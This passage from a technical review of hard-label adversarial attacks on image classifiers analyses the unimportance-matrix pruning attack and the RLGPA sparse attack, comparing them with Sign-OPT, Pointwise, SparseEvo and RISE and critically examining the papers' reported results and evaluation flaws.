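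The differences between dimensions are often smaller than that, because each result depends on all P dimensions in the group. In the linear example, the failure of the pair 1 and 4 lowers the score of dimension 4, although restoring dimension 1 alone would have caused the failure. The effect of one dimension is harder to detect in a larger group. If the effects add up and vary at random, and about half the tests succeed, a dimension whose contribution is one standard deviation above average lowers the success rate by about 0.4/√P. That is 13 percentage points for P = 10 and less than 2 for P = 500.

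The last column of the table estimates the correlation between the unimportance scores and the true contributions, ignoring its negative sign and the weights. Under the same assumptions, it is

√(a/(1 + a)), where a = (2/π)K/n.

P cancels out because doubling the group size doubles both the number of tests per dimension and the number of dimensions each test depends on. The factor 2/π also appears in the formula for Sign-OPT because the two stages collect similar information. Each scoring test moves the image in a random direction by restoring some of its dimensions, and shows only which side of the boundary the image lands on.

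Group size matters more when successes and failures are unbalanced. If a perturbation has no slack, larger groups usually make failure more likely, because the average effect of removing a group grows in proportion to its size P, while random differences between groups grow only with √P. When nearly every test fails, the unweighted scores mostly reflect how often each dimension was tested. Untested dimensions keep a score of 0, which is then among the highest, so the attack restores them first. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 attack, RLGPA, has an option that scores each dimension as (a + 1)/(a + r + 2), where a is the number of successful tests that included it and r is the number of failed ones. Each failed test lowers this score too, but by less each time. Without any successes, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/4. Zhou and colleagues describe these scores as a way to order dimensions, not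 as estimates of each dimension's causal effect.

A weak correlation can still be useful when the attack restores many dimensions at once, because some of the errors average out. The average contribution of the highest-scoring tenth of dimensions would be below the overall mean by about 0.11 standard deviations on ImageNet, 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on MNIST. If the perturbation has no slack, restoring all of these dimensions works only if their average contribution is zero or negative. On ImageNet, this requires the helpful and harmful changes in the original perturbation to nearly cancel out.

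In Zhou and colleagues' random groups, a harmful change can hide the loss of a helpful one, and the unimportance scores of both then rise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe a similar problem in attacks that flip the signs of changes in whole blocks. If a block mixes dimensions that should increase with others that should decrease, their effects partly offset each other, which they call "gain cancellation". In their own attack, they try to keep coherent regions of the image in one block. Keeping related dimensions together could also make Zhou and colleagues' tests more informative.

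### Random masks in explanation methods

Researchers also use random masks to explain a classifier's decisions. RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, darkens random parts of an image and records the model's confidence in a chosen class. The importance of pixel j is the average confidence over the masks that keep it visible, which RISE estimates from N masks as

S(j) ≈ (1/(N · E[M])) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(j).

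Here I is the image, f is the model's confidence, Mᵢ is the i-th mask, and E[M] is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this quantity as the mean prediction when a pixel is included, if one ignores mask smoothing.

RISE has three advantages over label-only scoring. It uses the model's confidence, so it can measure a small effect even if the label doesn't change. It also uses more queries, with 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. And it has much less to estimate for each image, because its masks start as a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, which RISE enlarges smoothly and shifts by a random amount. About half the masks keep any given cell, which gives each cell roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tests, compared with about three per dimension for the unimportance matrix on ImageNet.

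Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not masking pixels independently. The number of possible masks would be enormous, and small scattered changes could have adversarial effects that distort the explanation. The number of masks is also a problem for a sparse attack, but those adversarial effects are what it needs to measure. Coarse masks could reduce the noise, but they would make the attack less precise. In a 7 × 7 grid, each cell of an ImageNet image covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, which the attack would have to keep or restore together.

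RISE's maps can still be noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited number of masks, especially when objects vary in size. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that RISE typically needs thousands of masks to give stable results. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a later method, HSIC Attribution, that estimates the statistical dependence between masks and outputs and is more efficient than simple averaging.

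*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* also points out that random-mask methods usually reduce their results to one score per region. In the linear example, the attacker can restore dimension 4 with either dimension 2 or dimension 3, but not with both. Separate scores cannot express this condition, even with more masks and no noise. Pointwise can handle it because each of its tests takes earlier restorations into account.

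## The unimportance matrix in experiments

*Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared its pruning attack with Sign-OPT and other dense label-only attacks. With 4,000 queries, the pruning attack left 29% to 47% of the dimensions unchanged, depending on the dataset. With more queries, Sign-OPT found better perturbations and there was less to remove. The gains in L2 norm and success rate are less certain than the gains in sparsity, because nearly all the figures for the rival attacks come from an earlier paper.

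### Images, baselines and budgets

For the main tests, Zhou and colleagues drew 100 random images from each dataset. In the untargeted tests, they attacked only the images that the network classified correctly. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are small convolutional networks that Carlini and Wagner designed, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

The baselines in the main tests are the Boundary Attack, Guessing Smart, OPT and Sign-OPT. The Boundary Attack takes random steps near the decision boundary and keeps those that bring it closer to the original image. Guessing Smart improves on it by favouring low-frequency changes, which vary smoothly across the image. All four attacks minimise the size of the perturbation, not the number of changes. A fifth baseline, the Bayes attack, appears only in a test with 1,000 queries.

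For each dataset, the results include the median L2 norm, the share of pixels left unchanged, and the success rate under the usual L2 limit. Query budgets for untargeted attacks start at 4,000 and rise to 14,000 on MNIST, 12,000 on CIFAR-10 and 160,000 on ImageNet.

### Splitting 4,000 queries

The attack splits its queries between running Sign-OPT and scoring dimensions. To find the best split, Zhou and colleagues fixed the total at 4,000 queries and tried six Sign-OPT budgets, each with four values of P, the number of dimensions restored in each scoring test. If Sign-OPT gets all 4,000 queries, the attack is plain Sign-OPT.

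The percentage of changed dimensions rose steadily with Sign-OPT's share of the queries, reaching 100% when Sign-OPT used all 4,000. The median L2 norm fell and then rose, and was lowest with 3,000 Sign-OPT queries and 1,000 scoring queries on all three datasets. Stopping Sign-OPT earlier leaves a large perturbation, and pruning cannot shrink the changes it keeps, while running it longer leaves few queries for scoring. The last 1,000 queries are enough for fewer than five more Sign-OPT updates, which reduced the norm less than pruning did.

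The split therefore lets an attacker trade one norm for the other. Someone who cares mainly about sparsity could stop Sign-OPT before 3,000 queries and accept a larger L2 norm.

Zhou and colleagues probably chose these settings on the images they used for the main results, since the shares of changed pixels in the two experiments match to within rounding. Choosing the best of many settings on the test images makes an attack look slightly better than it is. Zhou and colleagues also applied the three-quarters rule to every larger budget without reporting tests of other splits.

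### Untargeted results

The table compares the complete attack with Sign-OPT alone, using the figures that Zhou and colleagues print for both.

| Dataset | Queries | Pixels unchanged | Median L2, Sign-OPT | Median L2, pruned | Success, Sign-OPT | Success, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 46.9% | 1.54 | 1.41 | 46.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST | 8,000 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.16 | 84.0% | 82.7% |
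| MNIST | 14,000 | 30.3% | 1.09 | 1.08 | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 33.8% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 18.2% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 7.5% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 28.6% | 5.71 | 4.76 | 8.0% | 38.5% |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 14.0% | 2.99 | 1.25 | 50.0% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 10.2% | 1.21 | 0.32 | 90.0% | 100% |

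Even at 4,000 queries, the pruned perturbations are far from sparse. They change about 416 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image and, if the percentages also apply to colour values, about 107,000 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image. By contrast, RLGPA, a 2026 attack by Zhou and colleagues, changes a median of 0.04% of the values in untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

Larger budgets also allow more scoring tests, which should make the scores more accurate. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, the correlation between the scores and the true contributions would rise from 0.67 to 0.86 on MNIST, from 0.41 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.06 to 0.38 on ImageNet. The attack still removed fewer dimensions, which supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation that a longer Sign-OPT run leaves fewer dimensions for the attack to remove.

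On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the advantage in L2 norm almost disappears after 4,000 queries. With 12,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the pruned perturbations have a slightly larger L2 norm than Sign-OPT's. Pruning can only reduce the L2 norm, so if the two runs are comparable, pruning reduced it by less than running Sign-OPT beyond 9,000 queries would have.

### Where the baseline figures come from

In their Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues had already published a table of the four rival attacks with the same datasets, budgets and limits. Of its 72 L2 norms and success rates, 71 are identical in Zhou and colleagues' table. Independent runs of randomised attacks would not agree this closely, so the figures are almost certainly copied.

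The success rates suggest that Zhou and colleagues did not use the same images for every attack, although they write that they did. Sign-OPT's rates are all whole percentages, as expected with 100 images. The pruned attack's three MNIST rates fit 53, 81 and 89 successes out of 98. Its CIFAR-10 rates fit 83 images and its ImageNet rates fit 78. These totals are close to what would remain of 100 random images after discarding those that the networks misclassify.

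Only Sign-OPT's L2 norm on ImageNet at 4,000 queries differs between the tables. It is 23.19 in Cheng and colleagues' table and 5.71 in the later one. The second figure may come from a new run, because Zhou and colleagues needed plain Sign-OPT at 4,000 queries for their experiment on splitting the budget. The success rate is 8.0% in both tables. If only the norm is new, the rise in success rate from 8.0% to 38.5% compares two different runs, and the fall in L2 norm from 5.71 to 4.76 is the better measure of pruning's effect.

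The two tables also label the same L2 numbers differently, as "average" in Cheng and colleagues' table and as medians in the later one. The numbers fit medians. For example, Sign-OPT's figure of 2.99 at 30,000 queries goes with a success rate of exactly 50% at a limit of 3.0, and the paper's text describes this result as a median.

Zhou and colleagues claim in their abstract that the L2 norm fell by 8.1% on MNIST with 47% of the pixels unchanged. But 8.1 is the percentage-point gain in success rate at 4,000 queries, from 46.0% to 54.1%. The L2 norm fell from 1.54 to 1.41, or about 8.4%, so the claimed reduction is nearly right. With about 100 different images for each success rate, however, the gain in success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points and could be due to chance.

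### How much pruning could reduce the L2 norm

Pruning lowers the squared L2 norm by the sum of the squares of the removed changes, which allows a rough check of the results. On ImageNet at 160,000 queries, the median L2 norm is 1.21 for Sign-OPT and 0.32 after pruning. If pruning alone produced this difference, the 10.2% of dimensions that the attack restored to their original values would have held 1 − (0.32/1.21)² ≈ 93% of the squared norm.

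Such a concentration is unlikely, because untargeted Sign-OPT starts from Gaussian noise and adds more random vectors to it, so the sizes of its changes should roughly follow a bell curve. In that case, the last column of the table gives the largest share of the squared norm that pruning could remove, which it would reach by always picking the largest changes.

| Dataset | Queries | Dimensions restored | Squared norm to remove | Most that pruning could remove |
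|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 46.9% | 16% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 33.8% | 15% | 82% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 28.6% | 31% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 14.0% | 83% | 54% |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 10.2% | 93% | 44% |

Pruning could easily account for the differences at 4,000 queries, but not for those on ImageNet at the two larger budgets. Even if the attack had removed exactly the largest 10.2% of the changes, the norm at 160,000 queries would have fallen only from 1.21 to about 0.90. In practice, pruning would explain even less, because it starts from Sign-OPT's result after 120,000 queries, whose norm should be no smaller than after 160,000.

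This test is approximate, because the figures are medians over different images, and the ratio of two medians can differ from the typical ratio for a single image. The bell-curve assumption could also fail after many updates. But a gap this large suggests that the two runs differed in more than pruning, perhaps in the images, the preprocessing or the software. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack in Cheng and colleagues' table has a norm of 1.51 on the same type of network, nearly five times the pruned attack's 0.32. A new comparison, with both attacks starting from the same Sign-OPT run, is therefore needed to confirm the large gains on ImageNet.

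### Targeted attacks

Zhou and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, with 8,000 queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Pixels unchanged | Median L2, Sign-OPT | Median L2, pruned | Success, Sign-OPT | Success, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.34% | 1.75 | 1.66 | 37.38% | 38.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 73.03% | 76.54% |
| ImageNet | 1.76% | 19.14 | 20.40 | 5.66% | 5.66% |

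Pruning had almost no effect on ImageNet. It left only 1.76% of the image unchanged (about 2,600 of the 150,528 values), although the text describes the number of attacked pixels as "greatly reduced". The median L2 norm was higher than Sign-OPT's, and both success rates could represent as few as 3 successes out of 53.

Noisy scores alone don't explain this failure, because the untargeted attack restored 28.6% of the dimensions on ImageNet with fewer scoring tests. The starting points probably matter more. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, in which harmful changes nearly cancel helpful ones, so it can restore many dimensions if its scores are even slightly better than chance. A targeted attack starts from an image of the target class. Its changes are more likely to work together, and removing many of them also removes some of the evidence for the target label.

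The CIFAR-10 result has a milder version of the problem with the large ImageNet budgets. To reduce the norm from 0.36 to 0.28, pruning 8.5% of the dimensions would have to remove 40% of the squared norm. The success rates are consistent with 65 successes out of 89 images for Sign-OPT and 62 out of 81 for the pruned attack, which again suggests that the two attacks were evaluated on different sets of images.

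### Results under the L∞ norm

The same method can prune a perturbation that Sign-OPT has optimised for the L∞ norm, the largest single change. Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if this norm was below 0.3 on MNIST, 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and 0.03 (untargeted) or 0.3 (targeted) on ImageNet.

| Test | Queries | Pixels unchanged | Median L∞, Sign-OPT | Median L∞, pruned | Success, Sign-OPT | Success, pruned |
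|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 15,000 | 77.84% | 0.2456 | 0.2692 | 64.62% | 69.39% |
| MNIST, targeted | 20,000 | 69.78% | 0.3772 | 0.3917 | 27.73% | 27.75% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 4,000 | 59.57% | 0.0357 | 0.0350 | 42.89% | 43.37% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 8,000 | 78.27% | 0.0533 | 0.0587 | 21.81% | 23.68% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 4,000 | 68.80% | 0.1265 | 0.1178 | 16.46% | 20.51% |
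| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 1.06% | 0.3207 | 0.3201 | 44.48% | 40.19% |

Under the L∞ norm, the pruned attack left far more pixels unchanged than under the L2 norm, except in targeted attacks on ImageNet. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so an attack that minimises it may make many of the other changes bigger than they need to be, which would allow pruning to remove more of them.

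The pruned attack's L∞ norm was lower than Sign-OPT's in three tests and higher in three. Pruning lowers this norm only if it removes all of the largest changes, so the queries used for scoring often bring no benefit. The Boundary Attack did better than both on untargeted MNIST, with a median norm of 0.2253 and a success rate of 77.38%. The pruned attack had the lowest norm in only half of the tests, although Zhou and colleagues claim that it has a higher success rate and a lower L∞ norm "in most cases".

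### A budget of 1,000 queries

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) presents the Bayes attack, which is designed to use very few queries. The attack builds the perturbation from a limited set of low-frequency waves instead of searching all the dimensions, which can reduce the search on ImageNet to 972 numbers. After each query, it updates a statistical model of which combinations of waves are likely to change the label, and uses the model to choose the next query. The resulting perturbations are smooth and dense.

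Zhou and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their Sign-OPT and Bayes figures match those in Shukla and colleagues' paper. The table gives the success rates at three L2 limits. It also includes a version of Sign-OPT that searches only low frequencies, which Shukla and colleagues tested but Zhou and colleagues left out.

| Network | Attack | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 20 |
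|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Sign-OPT | 13.74% | 24.68% | 43.51% |
| ResNet-50 | Low-frequency Sign-OPT | 13.99% | 29.26% | 55.97% |
| ResNet-50 | Bayes | 20.10% | 37.15% | 66.67% |
| ResNet-50 | Pruned Sign-OPT | 16.83% | 32.25% | 67.17% |
| VGG16 | Sign-OPT | 19.81% | 35.80% | 60.63% |
| VGG16 | Low-frequency Sign-OPT | 21.40% | 42.93% | 70.81% |
| VGG16 | Bayes | 24.04% | 43.46% | 71.99% |
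| VGG16 | Pruned Sign-OPT | 27.11% | 45.97% | 78.94% |

The pruned attack had a higher success rate than the Bayes attack at every limit on VGG16, but only at the loosest limit on ResNet-50. It left 48.35% of the pixels unchanged on VGG16 and 54.13% on ResNet-50. However, the Bayes attack used far fewer queries. It averaged 49 to 77 when it succeeded, while the pruned attack is designed to use its whole query budget.

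The high share of unchanged pixels is surprising because scores based on so few queries contain little information. With the usual split and groups of 500, the 250 scoring tests would leave about 44% of the dimensions untested, and the scores would have an estimated correlation of only 0.03 with the true contributions. But after 750 queries, Sign-OPT's perturbation is still close to random noise, so even a slight preference for removing harmful changes can be enough to preserve the wrong label.

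### Comparisons that are missing

Zhou and colleagues did not compare their method with any sparse attack, although the Pointwise attack was available when they submitted their paper in December 2022. In Schott and colleagues' tests on another ordinary MNIST network, Pointwise changed a median of 9 pixels with an L2 norm of 3.4. The unimportance-matrix attack changed about 416 pixels with an L2 norm of 1.41 at 4,000 queries. Neither attack is better on both norms, so the experiments do not support a general claim that the unimportance-matrix attack beats the best existing attacks on both.

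The experiments also do not test simpler ways to prune. An attacker could rank dimensions by the size of their changes, which needs no scoring queries, or restore them in random order. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the sparsity comes from the unimportance scores and how much from the large number of useless changes in Sign-OPT's perturbation.

Zhou and colleagues tested only undefended networks, although the weakness of dense perturbations against defences was one of their reasons for seeking sparser ones.

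### Newer dense attacks as a first stage

Label-only attacks published since Sign-OPT (2019) reach small perturbations with fewer queries. Many use a surrogate, a model that behaves somewhat like the target and that the attacker has full access to. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin) takes gradients from a surrogate and switches to estimates from label queries when those gradients stop helping. With 1,000 queries on one CIFAR-10 network, this attack succeeded on up to 82.0% of images, compared with 32.1% for Sign-OPT. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds surrogate gradients to Sign-OPT and reports that the perturbation shrinks faster.

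Xu and colleagues' momentum method needs no surrogate in its basic form. It estimates the gradient at the direction the search is about to reach instead of the current one. They report that it is more query-efficient than 13 other attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that, in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet network, its method's results after 1,000 queries are close to Sign-OPT's after 10,000.

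*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi et al., 2026) speeds up existing attacks by restricting their random vectors to a much smaller space, learned from a surrogate model and auxiliary images. The paper shows that the smallest perturbation of a linearised network is a combination of a few gradient vectors, at most one per class. Restricting the space makes the search easier but doesn't make the perturbation sparse, because each gradient vector can be nonzero at every pixel.

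A better first stage would probably leave fewer useless changes to prune. On CIFAR-10, the share of unchanged pixels already fell from 33.8% to 7.5% as Sign-OPT improved its perturbation. An attack that found an equally good perturbation in 4,000 queries would also leave few useless changes. At the L2 minimum, no dimension could be removed without first enlarging the perturbation, and the unimportance-matrix attack has no step that does this.

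Attacks that give every dimension a change of the same size are a partial exception. For example, DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, chooses a starting pattern from the image's frequencies, without any queries, and then flips the signs of whole regions. They cite earlier evidence that an attack can succeed more than 70% of the time if it gets the signs right for only the 20% to 30% of dimensions with the largest gradients. The remaining dimensions would be natural candidates for pruning. If their signs are also right, each still helps a little, so the attacker would have to enlarge the other changes to compensate. Even then, dropping the weakest dimensions could reduce both norms, as in the linear example with equal changes.

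## RLGPA: learning which dimensions to restore

RLGPA (reinforcement learning-guided granularity planning attack), which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2026, uses the results of earlier tests to choose what to test next. "Granularity" is the number of dimensions in each test. RLGPA keeps each successful restoration, as Pointwise and SparseEvo do, whereas the unimportance-matrix attack tests many groups of dimensions against one fixed perturbation and then prunes it once. The two attacks come from papers that share only one author, Chao Zhou. Unlike the unimportance-matrix attack, RLGPA is designed to reduce only the L0 norm, which it counts in individual colour values.

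### Testing and regrouping

RLGPA starts from an image that already has a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the target label. It then repeats these steps until it runs out of queries:

1. Choose a group size and a way of ordering the groups.
2. Divide all the dimensions that still differ from the original image into groups of about that size, and put the groups in order.
3. Restore the first group to its original values and query the model. Keep the restoration if the image is still adversarial, and undo it otherwise.
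4. Test the following groups in the same way, up to 32 in total, then return to step 1.

The group size is 0.4% of the dimensions still changed for coarse groups, 0.2% for medium ones and 0.1% for fine ones, rounded up. If all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image differ from the original at the start, a medium group contains 302 of them. It contains two when 1,000 changed values remain, and one when 500 or fewer remain. Restoring large groups removes changes quickly at first but, like using large batches in Pointwise, fails more often as fewer unnecessary changes remain.

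Rebuilding the groups separates necessary dimensions from unnecessary ones in the same group. When Zhou and colleagues kept the groups fixed in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the median number of changed values rose from 24.5 to 128. A rise of about this size is expected because medium groups on CIFAR-10 start with seven values, so two dozen necessary values in separate groups would leave about 170 values changed.

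### Three ways to order the groups

At the start of an ImageNet attack there are about 500 medium groups, and the attack tests only 32 before it rebuilds them. The order therefore decides which dimensions get tested at all. RLGPA has three orderings:

- **Smallest changes first** ("Primary" in the paper). The attack sorts the dimensions by the size of their changes and cuts the sorted list into groups.
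- **Largest mean change first** ("Safe"). The attack forms random groups and starts with the one whose changes are largest on average.
- **Memory.** The attack starts with the groups whose dimensions have the best record in earlier tests on the same image.

The first two can lead to different trade-offs between the norms. Suppose an attack on the linear classifier with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) starts with changes of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. These lower the score by 6.7, 1.7 more than necessary. If the attacker tests one dimension at a time, smallest change first, the fourth and second dimensions can be restored to their original values. Changes of 0.9 and 0.8 remain, with an L2 norm of 1.20. If the attacker starts with the largest change, only the third dimension can be restored. Restoring the first would raise the score by 3.6, which is too much, and restoring the third raises it by 1.6, which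 leaves too little surplus to restore another. Three changes remain, with a smaller L2 norm of 1.12.

Memory ordering gives each dimension the score

(accepted + 1)/(accepted + rejected + 2),

where "accepted" and "rejected" count the successful and failed tests that included the dimension. A group's score is the average over its dimensions.

Suppose the attack has tested dimensions A and B together, then A and C, and both tests failed. A scores 1/4, B and C each score 1/3, and D, which is untested, scores 1/2. The group of B and D averages 0.42 and the group of A and C averages 0.29, so the attack tests B and D first. If that test succeeds, the attack restores both to their original values and doesn't rank them again.

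An accepted test always removes its dimensions from the perturbation in this way. Every remaining dimension therefore has no accepted tests, and its score is 1/(rejected + 2). This means memory ordering amounts to testing the dimensions with the fewest rejected tests first.

Memory ordering is especially useful once each group contains a single dimension. A failed test leaves the image unchanged, so if a whole round of 32 smallest-first tests fails, another smallest-first round repeats the same failed tests, except where changes tie in size. Memory ordering moves the failed dimensions to the back of the queue, so the attack tests all the remaining dimensions before it retests any, much as Pointwise does.

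Late in the search, when at most 8% of the starting changes remained, Zhou and colleagues found that memory ordering with medium groups restored 0.459 dimensions per query, compared with 0.096 for largest-first and 0.038 for smallest-first. Repeated tests probably explain much of this difference. On CIFAR-10, 8% is at most 246 values, so every group would contain one dimension, and 0.459 would mean that 46% of the tests succeeded. Earlier, when between 8% and 35% of the changes remained, coarse smallest-first groups were the most productive, restoring 1.884 dimensions per query.

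### How the planner chooses

A small neural network, the planner, chooses the ordering and the group size. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying options, receiving a numerical reward for each result, and coming to prefer the options that lead to more reward. The planner has seven options:

| Ordering | Coarse groups | Medium groups | Fine groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes first | Yes | Yes | No |
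| Largest mean change first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | No | Yes | Yes |

Before each round of tests, the planner receives 56 numbers that describe how the attack is going. They include the share of the starting changes that remain, the share of the query budget left, the number of consecutive rounds that have restored nothing, and the recent results of each option. None of them describes the picture or where the changes are.

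The planner uses these numbers to estimate the total reward that would follow from each option. Each round of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.8, so a reward five rounds later counts for about a third as much. The attack normally takes the option with the highest estimate. To keep exploring, it sometimes picks an option at random, with a probability that starts at 15% for each image and falls towards 2%.

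The reward for a round depends mainly on the share of the tested dimensions that it restored. The reward for a given share is four times as large late in the search as early on, when restorations are easy. The reward also includes bonuses for late progress and for progress after a stall, and a small penalty if the round restores nothing. The attack stores each round's result and repeatedly trains the planner on random samples of these results. The planner and its stored results carry over from one image to the next, but the memory scores are reset.

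The planner chooses actions such as "test medium groups in memory order" rather than individual pixels, because these actions mean the same thing throughout an attack and on every image. The groups keep changing, so an action like "test group 5" would refer to different dimensions after every regrouping, and experience with it wouldn't help later.

Other attacks use reinforcement learning to choose where to perturb an image. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) mentions a 2020 method that searches for vulnerable patches and a 2024 framework that Song and colleagues later extended to segmentation. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-Box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* describes an agent that, at each step, adds distortion to sensitive regions of the image and removes it from less sensitive ones. RLGPA, by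 contrast, can only remove changes, and its planner chooses how to search for the ones to remove.

### Comparison with Pointwise and SparseEvo

Zhou and colleagues compared RLGPA with the two main label-only sparse attacks, using 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images for each type of attack. The table gives the median share of image values changed, followed by the success rate, for attacks on two ResNets. An attack succeeds if it changes no more than 5% of the values on CIFAR-10 or 1% on ImageNet.

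| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 | 0.59%; 91.0% | 2.15%; 85.0% | 0.33%; 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.59%; 96.0% | 2.15%; 86.0% | 0.26%; 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 42.24%; 0% | 2.10%; 90.0% | 8.69%; 24.0% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 22.36%; 11.0% | 1.81%; 95.0% | 0.85%; 99.0% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 2,000 | 0.24%; 68.0% | 0.26%; 87.0% | 0.04%; 96.0% |
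| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.16%; 80.0% | 0.23%; 87.5% | 0.04%; 99.5% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 74.64%; 0% | 2.75%; 20.0% | 1.16%; 45.5% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 65.64%; 0% | 0.70%; 71.5% | 0.34%; 88.5% |

RLGPA has the best result in every row except targeted CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, where SparseEvo succeeds on 90% of images and RLGPA on 24%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the planner improves as it works through the images, so its advantage shows mainly at larger budgets. But improvement from one image to the next doesn't explain why the attack would be slow in the first half of each image's budget.

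Group size is a more direct explanation. SparseEvo's published settings for targeted CIFAR-10 attacks remove 1% of the remaining pixels per query, while RLGPA's largest groups contain about 0.4% of the remaining values. Even if every test succeeded, RLGPA using only medium groups would need more than 1,000 queries to reduce the number of changed values from 3,072 to 5% of that. For targeted ImageNet attacks, SparseEvo's published rate is only 0.1% per query, and RLGPA is ahead at both budgets.

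In the targeted tests, RLGPA may change more pixels than SparseEvo while changing fewer colour values, because SparseEvo restores whole pixels and RLGPA restores individual values. On CIFAR-10, SparseEvo's 1.81% corresponds to about 19 pixels, while RLGPA's 0.85% corresponds to about 26 values, which could lie in 9 to 26 pixels. On ImageNet, SparseEvo changes about 351 pixels and RLGPA between 171 and 512. In the untargeted tests, RLGPA changes fewer pixels than SparseEvo however the changed values are spread across pixels.

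SparseEvo did worse here than in its original experiments. Its untargeted medians with the larger budgets are about three to four times the original ones, which were 0.49% on CIFAR-10 and 0.08% on ImageNet. RLGPA's medians are lower than those original figures too, although the images are different. Pointwise did better than the version Schott and colleagues describe could have, because that version restores at most one value per query. On targeted ImageNet attacks, Pointwise's median fell by about 13,500 values between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, so the version tested here must have restored several values at once.

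For reference, Zhou and colleagues also ran two white-box attacks, PGD0 and σ-zero, without counting their queries. The table shows the medians converted to approximate numbers of changed values. The RLGPA results use the larger of its two budgets in each test.

| Test | RLGPA | PGD0 | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 8 | 21 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 26 | 48 | 11 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 60 | 75 | 15 |
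| ImageNet, targeted | 512 | 557 | 135 |

PGD0 succeeded on 97% of images in targeted ImageNet attacks, and every other white-box success rate was 100%. RLGPA's sparsity was comparable to PGD0's, but σ-zero changed only a quarter to a half as many values as RLGPA. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe RLGPA's sparsity as comparable to that of both attacks. Cinà and colleagues published σ-zero as an untargeted attack, so Zhou and colleagues adapted its loss for the targeted tests.

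### Results on a vision transformer

A second comparison on ImageNet uses stricter limits and adds a vision transformer. These are the success rates.

| Test | Limit on changed values | Queries | ResNet, SparseEvo | ResNet, RLGPA | Transformer, SparseEvo | Transformer, RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.1% | 2,000 | 21.0% | 76.5% | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| Untargeted | 0.1% | 5,000 | 21.5% | 89.0% | 30.0% | 63.0% |
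| Untargeted | 0.5% | 2,000 | 68.5% | 92.0% | 74.0% | 51.5% |
| Untargeted | 0.5% | 5,000 | 72.0% | 99.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Targeted | 0.1% | 20,000 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Targeted | 0.5% | 10,000 | 11.5% | 27.0% | 14.0% | 49.0% |
| Targeted | 0.5% | 20,000 | 29.0% | 75.5% | 15.5% | 73.0% |

SparseEvo does better than RLGPA in one of these comparisons, the untargeted attack on the transformer with 2,000 queries and the looser limit. It appears to reach a moderate number of changes sooner on most images, while RLGPA reaches a very small number on more of them. At the 0.1% limit, which allows about 150 changed values, both attacks almost always fail when they must produce a particular label. White-box σ-zero reached that limit on 60.5% of images for the ResNet and 57.5% for the transformer, which means that both label-only attacks missed many such perturbations.

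### Which parts of the attack matter

Zhou and colleagues removed or replaced parts of RLGPA in targeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with 2,000 queries each. To count as successful, an attack could change at most 30 values, or 1% of the total.

| Version | Median values changed | Mean | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 24.5 | 35.6 | 59% |
| Memory ordering and medium groups only, no planner | 25.5 | 33.7 | 57% |
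| Fixed schedule of options | 30.5 | 33.5 | 50% |
| Planner chooses the ordering, groups always medium | 25.5 | 34.7 | 62% |
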